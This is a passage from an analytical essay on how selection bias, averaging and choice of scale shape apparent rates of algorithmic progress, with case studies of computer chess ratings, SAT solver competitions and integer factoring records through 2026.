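Suppose performance in each of 1,000 domains has a 10 percent chance of doubling each year and otherwise stays the same. Over 20 years, performance in a domain will double twice on average, but in about 43 domains it will double at least five times by luck. A report covering only those 43 would show an average of 5.3 doublings, or about one every four years, when the true rate is one every ten. Because the chosen domains have the same odds as the rest, they should average only two doublings over the next 20 years.

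The choice of when to write has a similar effect. If an author takes up a domain just after a doubling and looks back over five years, the record contains that doubling plus an expected 0.4 doublings from the other four years, for a total of 1.4, nearly three times the usual 0.5. In finance, *Survival* (Brown, Goetzmann and Ross, 1995) describes a similar effect in research on stock splits, where a company divides each share into several cheaper ones. Studies of splits in effect leave out shares whose price has fallen below its earlier average, which is enough to explain why the remaining shares seem to have climbed steadily before the split.

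Political scientists have debated the same mistake, which they call selecting on the dependent variable. It means choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) gives the example of research on fast-growing developing countries. Scholars often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, noticed that all five governments tightly controlled labor, and inferred that controlling labor helped growth.

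Geddes scored labor repression on a four-point scale in a much larger set of developing countries and compared it with their growth from 1960 to 1982. The relationship disappeared in this larger set, where differences in repression accounted for 7 percent of the variation in growth and the trend was slightly negative. Many slow-growing countries had also repressed labor, but they had been overlooked. Geddes argued that the five successes could not have supported the theory, though she did not claim to have disproved it, since a simple comparison of two variables could miss a real effect.

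She also tried a sample of East Asian countries, where repression did seem to go with growth and accounted for 56 percent of the variation. East Asia was growing much faster than most other regions, so choosing countries by region was nearly the same as choosing them for fast growth, even if nobody chose them for that reason. This version of her argument matters most for chess, SAT solving and factoring, because analysts chose them for their good data, which may itself depend on progress.

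Geddes's other example concerns the choice of an end date. In an essay on Chile, the economist Albert Hirschman suggested that inflation would come under control as competing groups learned that pushing up wages and prices got them nowhere. His figures stopped in 1961, after two years of unusually low inflation. When Geddes extended the series to 1972, she found no sign that the groups had learned this. Somebody who ends a performance record at its latest breakthrough, or during a quiet spell, also risks mistaking a temporary change for a lasting one.

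Choosing successes can also distort estimates of the returns to research effort, but here it may make them too low. Suppose domains with a little research gain 0, 2 or 4 doublings over some period, each equally likely, and domains with twice as much research gain 2, 4 or 6. The averages are 2 and 4, so the extra research brings two more doublings. An analyst who studies only domains with at least four doublings will find averages of 4 and 5, and conclude that the extra research brings only one. This estimate is too low because the domains with little research got into the sample only when they were lucky.

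The analyst would be wrong even about the selected domains. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on case studies in political science, discusses why selection bias should concern researchers even if they do not care whether their findings generalize.

Some studies filter cases by success for good reasons. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered cost records for 66 technologies, mainly those for which data were available. They dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. From the rates they list, costs fell by about 10 percent a year on average in the 53 they kept and about 8 percent in all 66. The filter suited their question because they wanted to forecast the costs of technologies that were improving. They did not treat 10 percent as the normal rate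 for technology in general, and it would be a mistake to read it that way.

They also found that costs fluctuate more in technologies that improve faster. Their fitted line puts typical yearly fluctuations at about 10 percent for a technology improving at 10 percent a year, and about 40 percent for one improving at 50 percent. If algorithms behave similarly, progress in a collection of success stories would tend to look less steady than in a fair sample, although the fluctuations would stay roughly in proportion to the rate of improvement.

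People can also select successes without meaning to, by giving up on failures. The best evidence of this comes from mutual funds, where records of the failures still exist. In *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002), Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues followed 2,071 American stock funds between 1962 and 1995, of which 725 closed before the end. The closed funds underperformed the survivors by about 4 percentage points a year. Counting only survivors inflated the average yearly return by 0.07 points in one-year samples and by about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years.

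The length of the sample matters because investment companies seem to close a fund after several poor years rather than one. Suppose they review the last three years' returns every December. A return from the final year of the sample has counted in one review, while a return from ten years earlier has counted in three. A longer sample contains a larger share of returns that helped their fund through all three reviews, so its average is higher. Carhart and colleagues prove that if one year's return alone decided whether a fund closed, the yearly bias would not depend on the sample's length.

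Researchers rarely abandon a problem after one bad year, so they probably behave more like investment companies that wait for several. If so, long performance records overstate how fast a typical domain improves, and the longest overstate it most. The effect of jumps that finish domains works in the opposite direction. A domain with a long record has been neither solved nor abandoned. If each of those endings arrives at a rate of 0.05 a year, about 18 domains out of 1,000 will last 40 years, all with steady records, and the rest will have ended in a breakthrough or a stall.

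Forecasters who extend a trend rely on a link between past and future progress, and it is harder to say how survival affects that link. Brown and colleagues (1992), in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, gave numerical examples in which leaving out defunct funds makes past returns appear to predict future ones. Carhart and colleagues found that leaving them out of actual fund records made the link look weaker. The direction of the effect depends on the rule that determines which funds disappear, and nobody has written down such a rule for research problems.

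### Averages over many instances

Averaging can make progress look smooth even when the sample of domains is fair. Suppose each of 200 test problems has a 5 percent chance of being solved in any year it is still unsolved. Programs will solve about 10 in the first year, give or take 3 (the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 3.1). The total will reach about 45 after five years, 80 after ten and 128 after twenty. On a graph, these totals form a smooth curve that gradually flattens, even though each solved problem went from unsolved to solved in a single step.

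A field's progress can look steadier just because it was tested on more problems. With 20 problems, programs would solve 1 in the first year, give or take 1, and the curve would have obvious steps and flat stretches. With 2,000, they would solve 100, give or take 10, and the curve would be smoother.

The flattening can also mislead. In this example it happens only because fewer unsolved problems remain, and programs still solve 5 percent of them every year. If some problems are harder than others, that percentage falls too. With 160 problems at a rate of 0.06 a year and 40 at 0.01, the proportions and rates in Vaupel and Yashin's example, the rate for the remaining problems drops from 0.05 at the start to about 0.028 after 40 years. An observer might well blame the drop on researchers running out of ideas, even though each unsolved problem's chance of being solved in a given year stayed constant.

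A smooth average still carries some information, because averaging smooths out only independent events. Suppose the 200 problems come in ten groups of 20, and one idea solves a whole group at once. Programs would still solve an average of 10 problems a year, but with a standard deviation of about 14. If one idea solved all 200, each year would bring a 95 percent chance of no progress and a 5 percent chance of solving the whole set. A smooth record on a large and varied test set is therefore evidence that no single idea solved most of the problems.

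A forecaster can use the average over many tasks directly to predict total performance, but not to predict when a program will first manage one particular task. The total may rise by a steady few percent a year while that task goes from impossible to easy in a few months. A chess rating, for example, is an average over many games and many kinds of position, so a program that suddenly learned to handle one type of endgame might gain only a few points.

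### When selection does no harm

A sample can be fair without being random, as long as the reason for choosing the cases has nothing to do with the result. Geddes relied on this when she tested Theda Skocpol's theory, based mainly on France, Russia and China, that foreign military threats help cause revolutions. She looked at nine Latin American countries that she judged to have the social structure the theory requires. Her choice wasn't random, but she saw no connection between being in Latin America and having a revolution. She found seven serious defeats in war with no revolution within 20 years, two revolutions with no such defeat before them, and only one case, Bolivia, that fit the theory. A forecaster could similarly use every problem in an old textbook, provided its author did not choose them for how they later turned out.

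Selection can also bias one measurement without biasing another. In the model of long records, suppose ordinary work improves every domain by 20 percent a year between jumps, whether the domain is jumpy or quiet. The surviving domains will then give the correct rate of ordinary progress, even though they are useless as a guide to jumps. That rate would be biased too if jumpy domains made faster or slower ordinary progress than quiet ones.

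Sometimes the forecaster only wants to know about the selected case. *Inference About Survivors* (2011) analyzes this situation for investments. How far an investor should mark down a surviving asset depends on how much the investor's uncertainty about it is shared with other assets. If the assets have nothing in common, the failure of the others is no evidence about the survivor, and its record needs no correction for survival. On this view, the usual corrections are generally too severe.

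That is somewhat reassuring for someone forecasting chess ratings from past chess ratings, but much less so for someone using chess to forecast AI. Chess is only relevant to AI if progress in different domains has something in common, and in that case the domains that closed or never got started are relevant too.

When several of these selection rules apply to the same record, their effects on the rate of progress may partly cancel, but their effects on smoothness mostly add up. An unusually steady record is therefore more reason to suspect selection bias than an unusually fast or slow one.

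| How the cases are chosen or combined | Effect on the apparent rate | Effect on the apparent smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping only domains with long records | Too low if jumps finish domains; none if domains stay open | Too smooth if jumps finish domains; none if domains stay open |
| Starting the record after the first breakthrough | Too low if the breakthrough was worth more than the wait; otherwise too high | Too smooth |
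| Picking success stories | Too high | Less smooth if authors pick dramatic gains; smoother if people drop domains that stall |
| Averaging over many test instances | None, if the set of instances stays the same | Smoother than progress on any one instance, unless one idea solves many at once |

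## The performance records of chess, SAT solving and factoring

Christiano's critic objected to studying domains with "slow consistent progress". Chess, SAT solving and factoring fit that description to very different degrees. Chess ratings have climbed at a fairly steady pace for decades, apart from a step around 2008. SAT solvers have improved unevenly, and factoring records rose quickly until 2009 and much more slowly after that.

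### Fifty Elo points a year

The best chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over the four decades before 2013, according to Grace. Under the Elo formula, a program with a 50-point lead can expect to score about 57 percent. A program ten years ahead, with a 500-point lead, can expect about 95 percent. At that rate, a chess program was outclassed within a decade or so, though whether that counts as slow progress is a matter of taste.

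Figures in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) allow a rough check over a longer period. A program from 1957 played at about 800, the level of a human beginner. The top program on the Swedish list reached 2902 in 2006 and 3558 in July 2020. The top rating therefore rose by about 43 points a year for the first 49 years and 47 points a year for the next 14. The 1957 rating comes from a graph that gives no source, so the close agreement may be partly luck. The later figures are more reliable and suggest that progress continued at about the old rate after Grace's report.

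Computer chess ratings rose at a similar pace before and after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and the top program on the Swedish list did not pass the highest human rating until 2006. A famous match can make such progress look sudden. Many people took Deep Blue's victory as the moment when computers overtook humans at chess, but a match result doesn't establish a rating.

### The step in 2008

The largest irregularity that AI Impacts found in the Swedish list between 1984 and 2018 came in 2008, when the top rating jumped by about four years' worth of progress. The association changed computers that year, just as a new leading program, Rybka 3, arrived.

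Other rating lists help separate the two causes. The Computer Chess Ratings List and the Chess Engine Grand Tournament also recorded large jumps when Rybka 3 appeared, although neither had changed its hardware. The jump on the Swedish list was roughly 120 points larger, which matches the average gain on that list that year. Rybka and the hardware therefore both seem to have contributed.

On the Computer Chess Ratings List, which adjusts for hardware, the leading program of 2013 was rated 256 points higher than the leading program of 2006. Grace writes that virtually all of this gain seems to have come in one jump. She also describes two large steps on the same list, in 2006 and 2008, both from new versions of Rybka. Twelve other changes of the top program are much harder to see on her graph.

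If one step did account for nearly all of the 256 points, it was worth about five years of progress at 50 points a year. But that rate includes gains from faster computers, which this list leaves out. If hardware supplied about half of the usual gain, as Grace very tentatively estimates, software added about 25 points a year. The step was then worth about ten years of software progress, which is right at AI Impacts' threshold for a large jump. The calculation is crude, and if the points came from two steps, each was smaller. It is still a reason to be careful with the claim that chess has had no ten-year jumps, because AI Impacts measured the 2008 gain against total progress, while the dispute is about algorithms.

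### Neural networks

AlphaZero appears to have been less than 100 points stronger than Stockfish 8, the leading conventional program it competed with, although teaching itself to judge positions made it a good candidate for a jump. Its developers' graph puts its rating just below 3500 in 2017, and hippke estimates that Stockfish 8 was at roughly 3400. A gap of that size is less than two years of progress at the usual rate, and by 2019 the top program on the Swedish list had a rating of 3529. Ratings from different sources are only loosely comparable, but an error of a few dozen points would not make AlphaZero a ten-year jump.

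*Estimating Idea Production* reported a visible break in Stockfish's record when the program adopted a small neural network in 2020. The July 2020 rating on the Swedish list is from just before that version's release, so it doesn't include the effect. At 47 points a year, a jump equal to ten years of progress would have required a gain of 470 points. The new version would have had to score about 94 percent against the old one, which is very difficult because strong programs draw so many of their games. A gain of 100 points would have equaled about two years of progress. The change to neural networks therefore shows up in the ratings as a step, but probably one equal to a few years of progress at most.

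It may have been a bigger advance in understanding chess than the ratings suggest. There is a limit to how well anyone can play chess, and as programs approach it, even a much better program will draw most games against a good one. If it wins 10 games out of 100 and draws the rest, it scores 55 percent, which is a lead of only 35 Elo points. AI Impacts says it knows of no particular upper bound on chess performance, and nobody knows how close the best programs are to perfect play. But a steady Elo record above 3500 is weaker evidence against a sudden advance than a steady record around 2000 would be.

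### What the SAT competitions measured

To compare SAT solvers across competitions, Grace took the best time on each of 189 industrial and handcrafted formulas and divided it by the best time two years earlier. A formula whose best time fell from 100 seconds to 40 had a ratio of 0.4. She averaged the ratios, which gave a ten-second formula as much weight as one that took an hour. A sum of the times would have depended almost entirely on the slowest formulas, because the times ranged over about six orders of magnitude.

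The average ratio was 0.65, so solvers needed 35 percent less time after two years, or about 19 percent less per year. But the yearly reduction was 13 percent between 2007 and 2009 and 36 percent between 2009 and 2011. The organizers used different computers in 2011, with a slightly slower clock speed but more memory, and Grace doubted that this could explain the difference. The figure for 2009 to 2011 also comes from only 51 formulas, compared with 138 for the earlier period. Even so, the rate nearly tripled from one period to the next, which isn't very consistent.

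Results for randomly generated formulas varied too. Because the organizers used new formulas every time, Grace compared formulas of the same type. The 25th percentile of solving times fell by 12 percent a year, and the 75th percentile fell by 29 percent. Several figures in her tables are higher than the 5 to 15 percent a year in her summary.

Progress varied much more from one formula to another. The ratios of new to old solving time were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so about as many formulas took around a tenth of their earlier time as took around nine-tenths. Solving times hardly changed for about 6 percent of the formulas, and a few formulas took two to ten times longer than before. Solving times improved by 9 percent a year for formulas that had taken less than a second, and by 24 percent a year for those that had taken more than 100 seconds. If the organizers had kept using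 the same formulas, progress would probably have appeared to slow as the formulas became easy.

Grace warned that her method makes progress look too slow when solving times vary by luck. Suppose solving a formula takes either 10 or 20 seconds, with equal probability, and solvers do not improve. The ratio of the later time to the earlier time has a 50 percent chance of being 1, a 25 percent chance of being 2 and a 25 percent chance of being 0.5. The average ratio is 1.125, so solvers seem to have become 12.5 percent slower.

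Averaging the ratios also gives very large improvements little weight. If the time to solve a formula falls from 1,000 seconds to 100, the ratio is 0.1, and if it falls to 1 second, the ratio is 0.001. The second improvement is a hundred times larger, but substituting it for the first in a set of 189 ratios would lower the average by only about 0.0005. Grace's measure is reasonable for typical progress but poor for finding jumps.

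### From timing out to under a second

Jumps are easy to find in Marques-Silva's handpicked formulas. One formula, bf1355-638, took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a speedup of about 16,000 times that no ordinary change of computer would explain. At the competitions' average of 19 percent less time a year, the same gain would take about 46 years. In the five years after 1996, the time fell only another elevenfold.

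Other formulas remained unsolved for longer. In 1994, 1996 and 1998, solvers failed to finish one formula from hardware checking within 3,000 seconds, but in 2001 a solver finished it in 2.9 seconds. Another, c6288, was still unsolved in 2001 and in a later comparison that included a solver from 2008. Anyone who tracked just one of these formulas would have seen years of failure and then a sudden solution, or no solution at all.

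The later comparison tested five solvers on nine formulas, with a limit of 1,800 seconds. The 1994 solver finished two of them and the 1996 solver finished four. Two solvers from 2003 finished six and seven, and the 2008 solver also finished seven. These totals look like gradual progress that is leveling off, because they combine sudden advances that happened at different times. Newer solvers were not always faster on individual formulas. One formula took 0.17 seconds with the better 2003 solver and 0.93 seconds with the 2008 solver.

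These formulas can't give an average rate of improvement, but they show that solvers could make large leaps on real problems. Neither they nor the competition results support the claim that SAT solving improves slowly and consistently on a given formula.

### A jump in theory

In October 2026, OpenAI claimed a different kind of advance, on 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each bracket contains at most three variables. According to the exponential time hypothesis, any algorithm for 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case, which means roughly that each extra variable multiplies the work by at least some fixed factor greater than 1. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that an OpenAI model found an algorithm whose time grows more slowly than this. The algorithm counts all the solutions of a formula,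 which is more than SAT requires.

Slower growth could mean, for example, a hypothetical algorithm that takes 2^√n steps for n variables. For 100 variables, it would need 2¹⁰ or 1,024 steps, while trying every combination would take about 10³⁰. OpenAI did not claim this speed, and a real algorithm of this kind may have so much fixed overhead that it is slower on every formula anyone would want to solve.

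Anthropic announced its own refutation of the hypothesis a few hours later. Both companies checked their proofs with Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. People still need to confirm that the statements checked in Lean match the claims. The computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams are helping to organize an independent review. Impagliazzo and Paturi first proposed the hypothesis, and Williams had long doubted it.

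According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), both algorithms are purely theoretical, and Anthropic's paper says explicitly that nothing follows for solving formulas in practice. Practical solvers had already avoided the worst case on many useful formulas. Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* quotes Williams as saying that people solve SAT fairly well in practice and use it all the time to verify designs. If the new proofs are right, SAT's worst-case guarantees have improved enormously, and an analyst who follows competition times would not notice.

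### Two sieves for factoring

The move from the quadratic sieve to the number field sieve brought a similar change in how the computation needed for factoring grows with the size of the number, but this change mattered in practice. Both methods look for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number to be factored.

To factor 1,649, the quadratic sieve squares whole numbers just above the square root of 1,649 and subtracts 1,649 from each square. This gives 41² − 1,649 = 32, 42² − 1,649 = 115 and 43² − 1,649 = 200. Neither 32 nor 200 is a square, but their product is 6,400, which is 80². The product of 41 and 43 is 1,763, which is 114 more than 1,649. The difference 114² − 80² is 6,596, which equals both 4 × 1,649 and (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), or 34 × 194. Since 1,649 divides this product but neither 34 nor 194, it must share a factor with each. Those factors are 17 and 97, and their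 product is 1,649.

The program finds such combinations by keeping results that have only small prime factors. Here 32 is 2⁵ and 200 is 2³ × 5², so their product is 2⁸ × 5², which is a square because both exponents are even. The program can discard 115, which is 5 × 23. To factor a large number, it collects a great many of these results and solves a huge system of equations to decide which to multiply together.

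Large numbers rarely have only small prime factors. To factor a 250-digit number, the quadratic sieve has to find some that do among results with at least about 125 digits. The number field sieve uses more complicated algebra to replace each of these results with a pair of smaller numbers, which are more likely to have only small factors. *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units* describes the number field sieve as the fastest publicly known method for sufficiently large numbers.

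Mathematicians estimate the cost of both methods for a number N with the formula

L(a, c) = exp(c × (ln N)^a × (ln ln N)^(1 − a)).

The value of a matters most for large numbers. The running time is a power of N itself when a = 1, as in trial division, and would be only a power of ln N, which is proportional to the number of digits, if a were 0. The quadratic sieve has a = 1/2 and c = 1, and the number field sieve has a = 1/3 and c of about 1.92. These estimates leave out smaller terms that matter in practice, so the figures below are mainly useful for comparing sizes and methods.

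| Digits in the number | Trial division | Quadratic sieve | Number field sieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁵⁰ | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 150 | 10⁷⁵ | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| 200 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 1.2 × 10²³ | 4.0 × 10²¹ |
| 250 | 10¹²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 6.9 × 10²³ |
| 300 | 10¹⁵⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁹ | 6.5 × 10²⁵ |

The quadratic sieve is about three times faster than the number field sieve for 100-digit numbers. The number field sieve is about three times faster at 150 digits, 270 times faster at 250 and more than 2,000 times faster at 300. Going from 250 digits to 260 multiplies the running time of trial division by 100,000, of the quadratic sieve by 4 and of the number field sieve by 2.6.

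According to the formulas, the quadratic sieve and the number field sieve perform equally well at roughly 125 digits, which was near the record when people changed methods. A large group factored RSA-129, a 129-digit number, with the quadratic sieve in 1994. The next record was RSA-130, factored with the number field sieve in 1996, so one of the most important advances in factoring at first raised the record by only one digit. People had no reason to switch until the new method was about as good as the old one, and its advantage then grew with the size of the numbers. AlphaZero also entered the chess record near the level of its strongest rivals. When people record only the best result by any method, a new method with much better prospects can appear without a jump in the record.

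The quadratic sieve has since fallen far behind the number field sieve. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, a modern version of the quadratic sieve for graphics processors (GPUs), factors a 100-digit number in under a minute on a data-center GPU. The largest number its developers report factoring has 155 digits, while the record for the number field sieve is 270 digits.

### The factoring record since 2005

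Grace found that the factoring record grew by about 5.5 digits a year over the two decades before her report. LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records* gives the dates of records from 2005 to 2020, and two more followed in September 2026. Some of the numbers are named for their length in decimal digits and others for their length in bits. RSA-768 and RSA-896 are named for their bits, and have 232 and 270 decimal digits.

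| Date | Number | Decimal digits | Gain over the previous record | Time since the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2005 | RSA-200 | 200 | | |
| December 2009 | RSA-768 | 232 | 32 | 4.6 years |
| December 2019 | RSA-240 | 240 | 8 | 10 years |
| February 2020 | RSA-250 | 250 | 10 | 3 months |
| September 2026 | RSA-260 | 260 | 10 | 6.5 years |
| September 2026 | RSA-896 | 270 | 10 | Less than a month |

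The factoring record grew by 7 digits a year between 2005 and 2009, and then by fewer than 2 a year until 2020. If it had grown at Grace's rate of 5.5 digits a year after 2009, it would have reached about 324 digits by September 2026. Someone who stopped looking in 2009 would have seen fast, steady progress and missed the ten-year wait that followed, which ended with two records in three months.

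New ideas had little to do with that timing. The same team factored RSA-240 and RSA-250 with the same free software. The second computation took about 2,700 core-years (a core-year is the work one processor core does in a year), according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). In Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, team member Emmanuel Thomé called factoring RSA-260 "certainly feasible" and said he would expect it to take roughly three times as much work, close to the 2.6 times that the formula gives. A group with enough computers could presumably have factored RSA-260 years earlier, but nobody did. Somebody has to pay for a new factoring record, and the RSA prizes had ended long before.

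Eric Lu of Cognition, an AI company, factored RSA-260 on September 3, 2026. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that he ran the number field sieve on GPUs for about 4,900 GPU-days, at an estimated cost of $414,000. AI coding agents helped him write and optimize the GPU code and tune its settings. Lu estimated that sieving, the most expensive step, cost about a tenth of what it would have with the best previously public methods. He stressed that he had not found a new mathematical attack.

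Later that month, Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the factors of RSA-896. The computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, using up to 2,048 GPUs at once, according to Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* (2026). Anthropic's model Claude had helped adapt the same free software to GPUs. Weis, too, said that the work had not significantly improved the algorithm itself.

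Whether the factoring record jumped in September 2026 depends on the trend used for comparison. Between December 2009 and February 2020, the record grew by 1.8 digits a year. At that rate, it would have reached about 261 digits by September 2026, so RSA-260 was factored almost exactly on schedule and RSA-896 about five years early. Compared with the much faster growth before 2009, both were late.

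In November 2026, there were rumors that an AI company had broken 2,048-bit keys, the usual minimum for encryption today, but no public demonstration followed. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that factoring a number of that size would take roughly ten billion times as much effort as factoring RSA-260.

Theoretical guarantees for factoring have also improved suddenly. The number field sieve appears to have a = 1/3, but nobody had proved this without unproven assumptions. The best proven guarantee, from 1992, had a = 1/2. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that Cogentic, an AI system at Google, claims to have proved a guarantee with a = 1/3. But its c is over 100, compared with 1.92 for the number field sieve. For a 250-digit number, this allows for more than 10¹²⁰⁰ steps, while trial division needs at most 10¹²⁵. The guarantee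 is useful only for numbers far larger than any factored in practice.

Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$*, makes a similar claim about algorithms that use no random choices. The best earlier guarantee for these was about N^(1/5) steps, or 10⁵⁰ for a 250-digit number, which is far more than the number field sieve needs in practice. Rousseau uses part of the counting method from the new SAT results and claims a number of steps that eventually grows more slowly than any fixed power of N. If the proof is right, it would greatly improve the guarantee for deterministic factoring but would not affect which number anyone can factor next.

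### Choosing a scale

Even without such extreme cases, the choice of scale affects whether progress looks fast or slow. Grace gives the example of chess, where doubling a program's speed doubles the number of positions it examines, but searching one level deeper takes about six times the speed. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson had versions of his program Belle play each other at different search depths, and found that each extra level was worth about 200 Elo points between ratings of 1400 and 2000. Above 2000, extra levels brought smaller gains.

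| Speed | Positions examined | Extra levels searched | Approximate Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1400 |
| 6 times | 6 times | 1 | 1600 |
| 36 times | 36 times | 2 | 1800 |
| 216 times | 216 times | 3 | 2000 |

If computers double in speed every two years, the change from the first row to the last takes about 15 and a half years. Over that time, a graph of positions examined will curve sharply upward, while graphs of search depth and Elo will be straight lines. All three graphs describe the same program, so whether its progress looks explosive or steady depends on the scale used to measure it.

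Elo is a kind of logarithmic scale. An extra 400 points multiplies the ratio of points won to points lost by ten, so a steady gain of 50 points a year raises that ratio by a third every year. By that measure, progress in chess has been exponential. Grace notes that progress that is slowing on one scale is always accelerating on some other. In machine translation, for example, going from 90 to 91 percent accuracy and going from 30 to 31 are both gains of one percentage point, but the first removes a tenth of the remaining errors and the second about a seventieth. Grace thinks the first probably makes the software much more useful.

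She suggests that a forecaster who wants to know whether AI could speed up its own improvement should measure performance in the same way as the resources that go into it. The forecaster would then measure the computation needed to reach a fixed result rather than Elo points or digits. This is good advice, but the forecaster still has to choose the result. The times needed to solve easy and hard formulas can improve at very different rates, as they did in the SAT competitions.

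Measuring progress in digits also makes large changes in cost look small. By the number field sieve formula, a tenfold reduction in cost would let a team with a fixed budget go from 250 digits to about 275, an increase of only 10 percent. A 1,024-bit number has 24 percent more digits than RSA-250, but by the same formula it would take about 200 times as much work. That is roughly 540,000 core-years, in line with the estimate of 500,000 to 1,000,000 in Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026). Steady growth in digits can therefore conceal a great deal of progress, and a jump in digits would mean an enormous advance.

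Some advances don't affect the largest number factored. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had found a better way to attack many keys of the same size together. The method cuts the average cost of each additional 1,024-bit key about 30-fold, according to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026). It doesn't help to factor a single challenge number.

Хакер reported in October that researchers had found a way to forge RSA signatures without factoring. For a 1,024-bit key, the attack took about 1,380 core-years, at least 360 times less than the estimate for factoring the key. It works only if the attacker has temporary access to a service that applies the secret key to unprotected data, which most common uses of RSA don't provide. Where the attack works, forging a signature now takes far less computation, but the factoring record has stayed the same.

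## Experiments that run old programs on new hardware and new programs on old

A program's rating or solving time depends on both the software and the computer it runs on. Steady improvement could therefore come from steady research, faster computers, or both. To separate the two effects, several people have run old programs on modern computers and modern programs on old or artificially slowed ones.

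### Christiano's two matches

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano proposed two matches. The first measures how little computation a new program needs to beat an old program running on the hardware of its day. The second measures how much computation the old program needs to beat the new one running on modern hardware. In his made-up example, the new program needs 1 percent of the old hardware's computation, while the old program needs 10,000 times that of the modern hardware.

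The two results differ because newer software is better adapted to bigger computers, which is the third of Christiano's factors. The first match measures improvement at the job the old program was written for, here a factor of 100. The second match also includes the benefit of designing for a large machine, so adaptation accounts for the remaining factor of 100. Christiano needed the first figure to predict what a huge increase in software research would achieve. He warned that this figure would be too low if programmers had stopped trying to improve play on small machines.

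One proposed experiment would match Fritz, the 1995 computer chess champion, against a recent version of Stockfish limited to as much memory as Fritz's machine had. It would also exclude opening books and endgame tables that took large computers to produce, because they would make human research look more productive than it was.

### Kasparov's level on a 1990s computer

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, the forum user hippke had already run an experiment much like the first match, limiting how many positions Stockfish 8 could examine and playing it against slower copies of itself and several older programs. Stockfish's rating fell to Kasparov's 2850 at 68 million instructions per second (MIPS), and a 486 processor from 1994 ran at about 70 MIPS. On this estimate, a home computer with modern software could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue beat him.

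In July 2021, hippke repeated the experiment more carefully in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. Stockfish 8 had a rating of 3302 when it examined about 17.5 million positions per move. hippke halved that number twelve times and measured the loss in rating each time. Some of the results were:

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
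| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 8,500 | 2238 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

The first halving of computation lowered the rating by 14 points and the last lowered it by 335. The gain from doubling computation therefore depended heavily on how much the program already had, although chess programmers often assume it is about 70 points. The share of a rating gain that an analyst credits to hardware will depend on how much computation the comparison starts with.

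The second experiment used Stockfish's measured speed on old processors instead of their MIPS ratings. hippke now estimated that Stockfish 8 could have reached Kasparov's level in 1997, about ten years before home computers did with the programs of their time. The table seems to allow an earlier date. A rating of 2850 takes about 83,000 positions per move, or 3,700 a second at the 22.5 seconds per move used for the 3302 rating, and hippke lists a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 at 6,200 a second. With either date, better software was worth roughly a decade of faster home computers.

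Stockfish's advantage shrank on the slowest machines, where no program can search very far. Leela Chess Zero, which is built around a large neural network, also performed poorly on slow hardware, needing about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach an Elo rating of 3000. Both results suggest that some advances in chess software help only on faster computers.

### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

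Early versions of Fritz could not communicate with modern testing software, so for the second match hippke tried Rebel 6, from a line of programs that had once been among the strongest. It lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish, which showed that it was weaker but not by how much. hippke then settled for two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares hardware and software progress, using a good processor from each year that cost less than $1,000. Stockfish examined 10 million positions a second on the 2013 processor and 78 million on the 2021 one, about eight times as many. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computation as Stockfish 13 to play equally well, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35.

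Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo points with eight times the computation. Stockfish 3 and the later version were 379 points apart on the Computer Chess Ratings List and 631 points apart in the Stockfish developers' own tests. hippke concluded that computation explained 30 to 50 percent of progress over the eight years and algorithms explained the rest.

That calculation probably overstates hardware's share. Both rating gaps compare the programs on equal hardware, so they exclude the effect of faster computers, and the 189 points should be added to them. The total gain is then 568 or 820 points, and hardware's share is 33 or 23 percent. Counting doublings of computation gives a similar answer without using ratings. Hardware became eight times faster, which is three doublings, and the software gain was equivalent to 32 times as much computation, which is five. Hardware therefore contributed three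 of the eight doublings, or about 38 percent.

All the games were played with 30 seconds or less for the whole game. hippke expected longer games to give similar results but did not test this. No one ran the first match with the same two versions, so an unknown part of the factor of 32 comes from adaptation to bigger computers.

### Memory and related opponents

Chess programs store positions they have analyzed in a hash table, so they don't have to repeat the work when a different order of moves leads to the same position. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that modern programs rely on much larger tables than old ones, which would make adaptation to newer hardware an important part of their progress. In the 2020 experiment, Stockfish 8 had a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on a 486.

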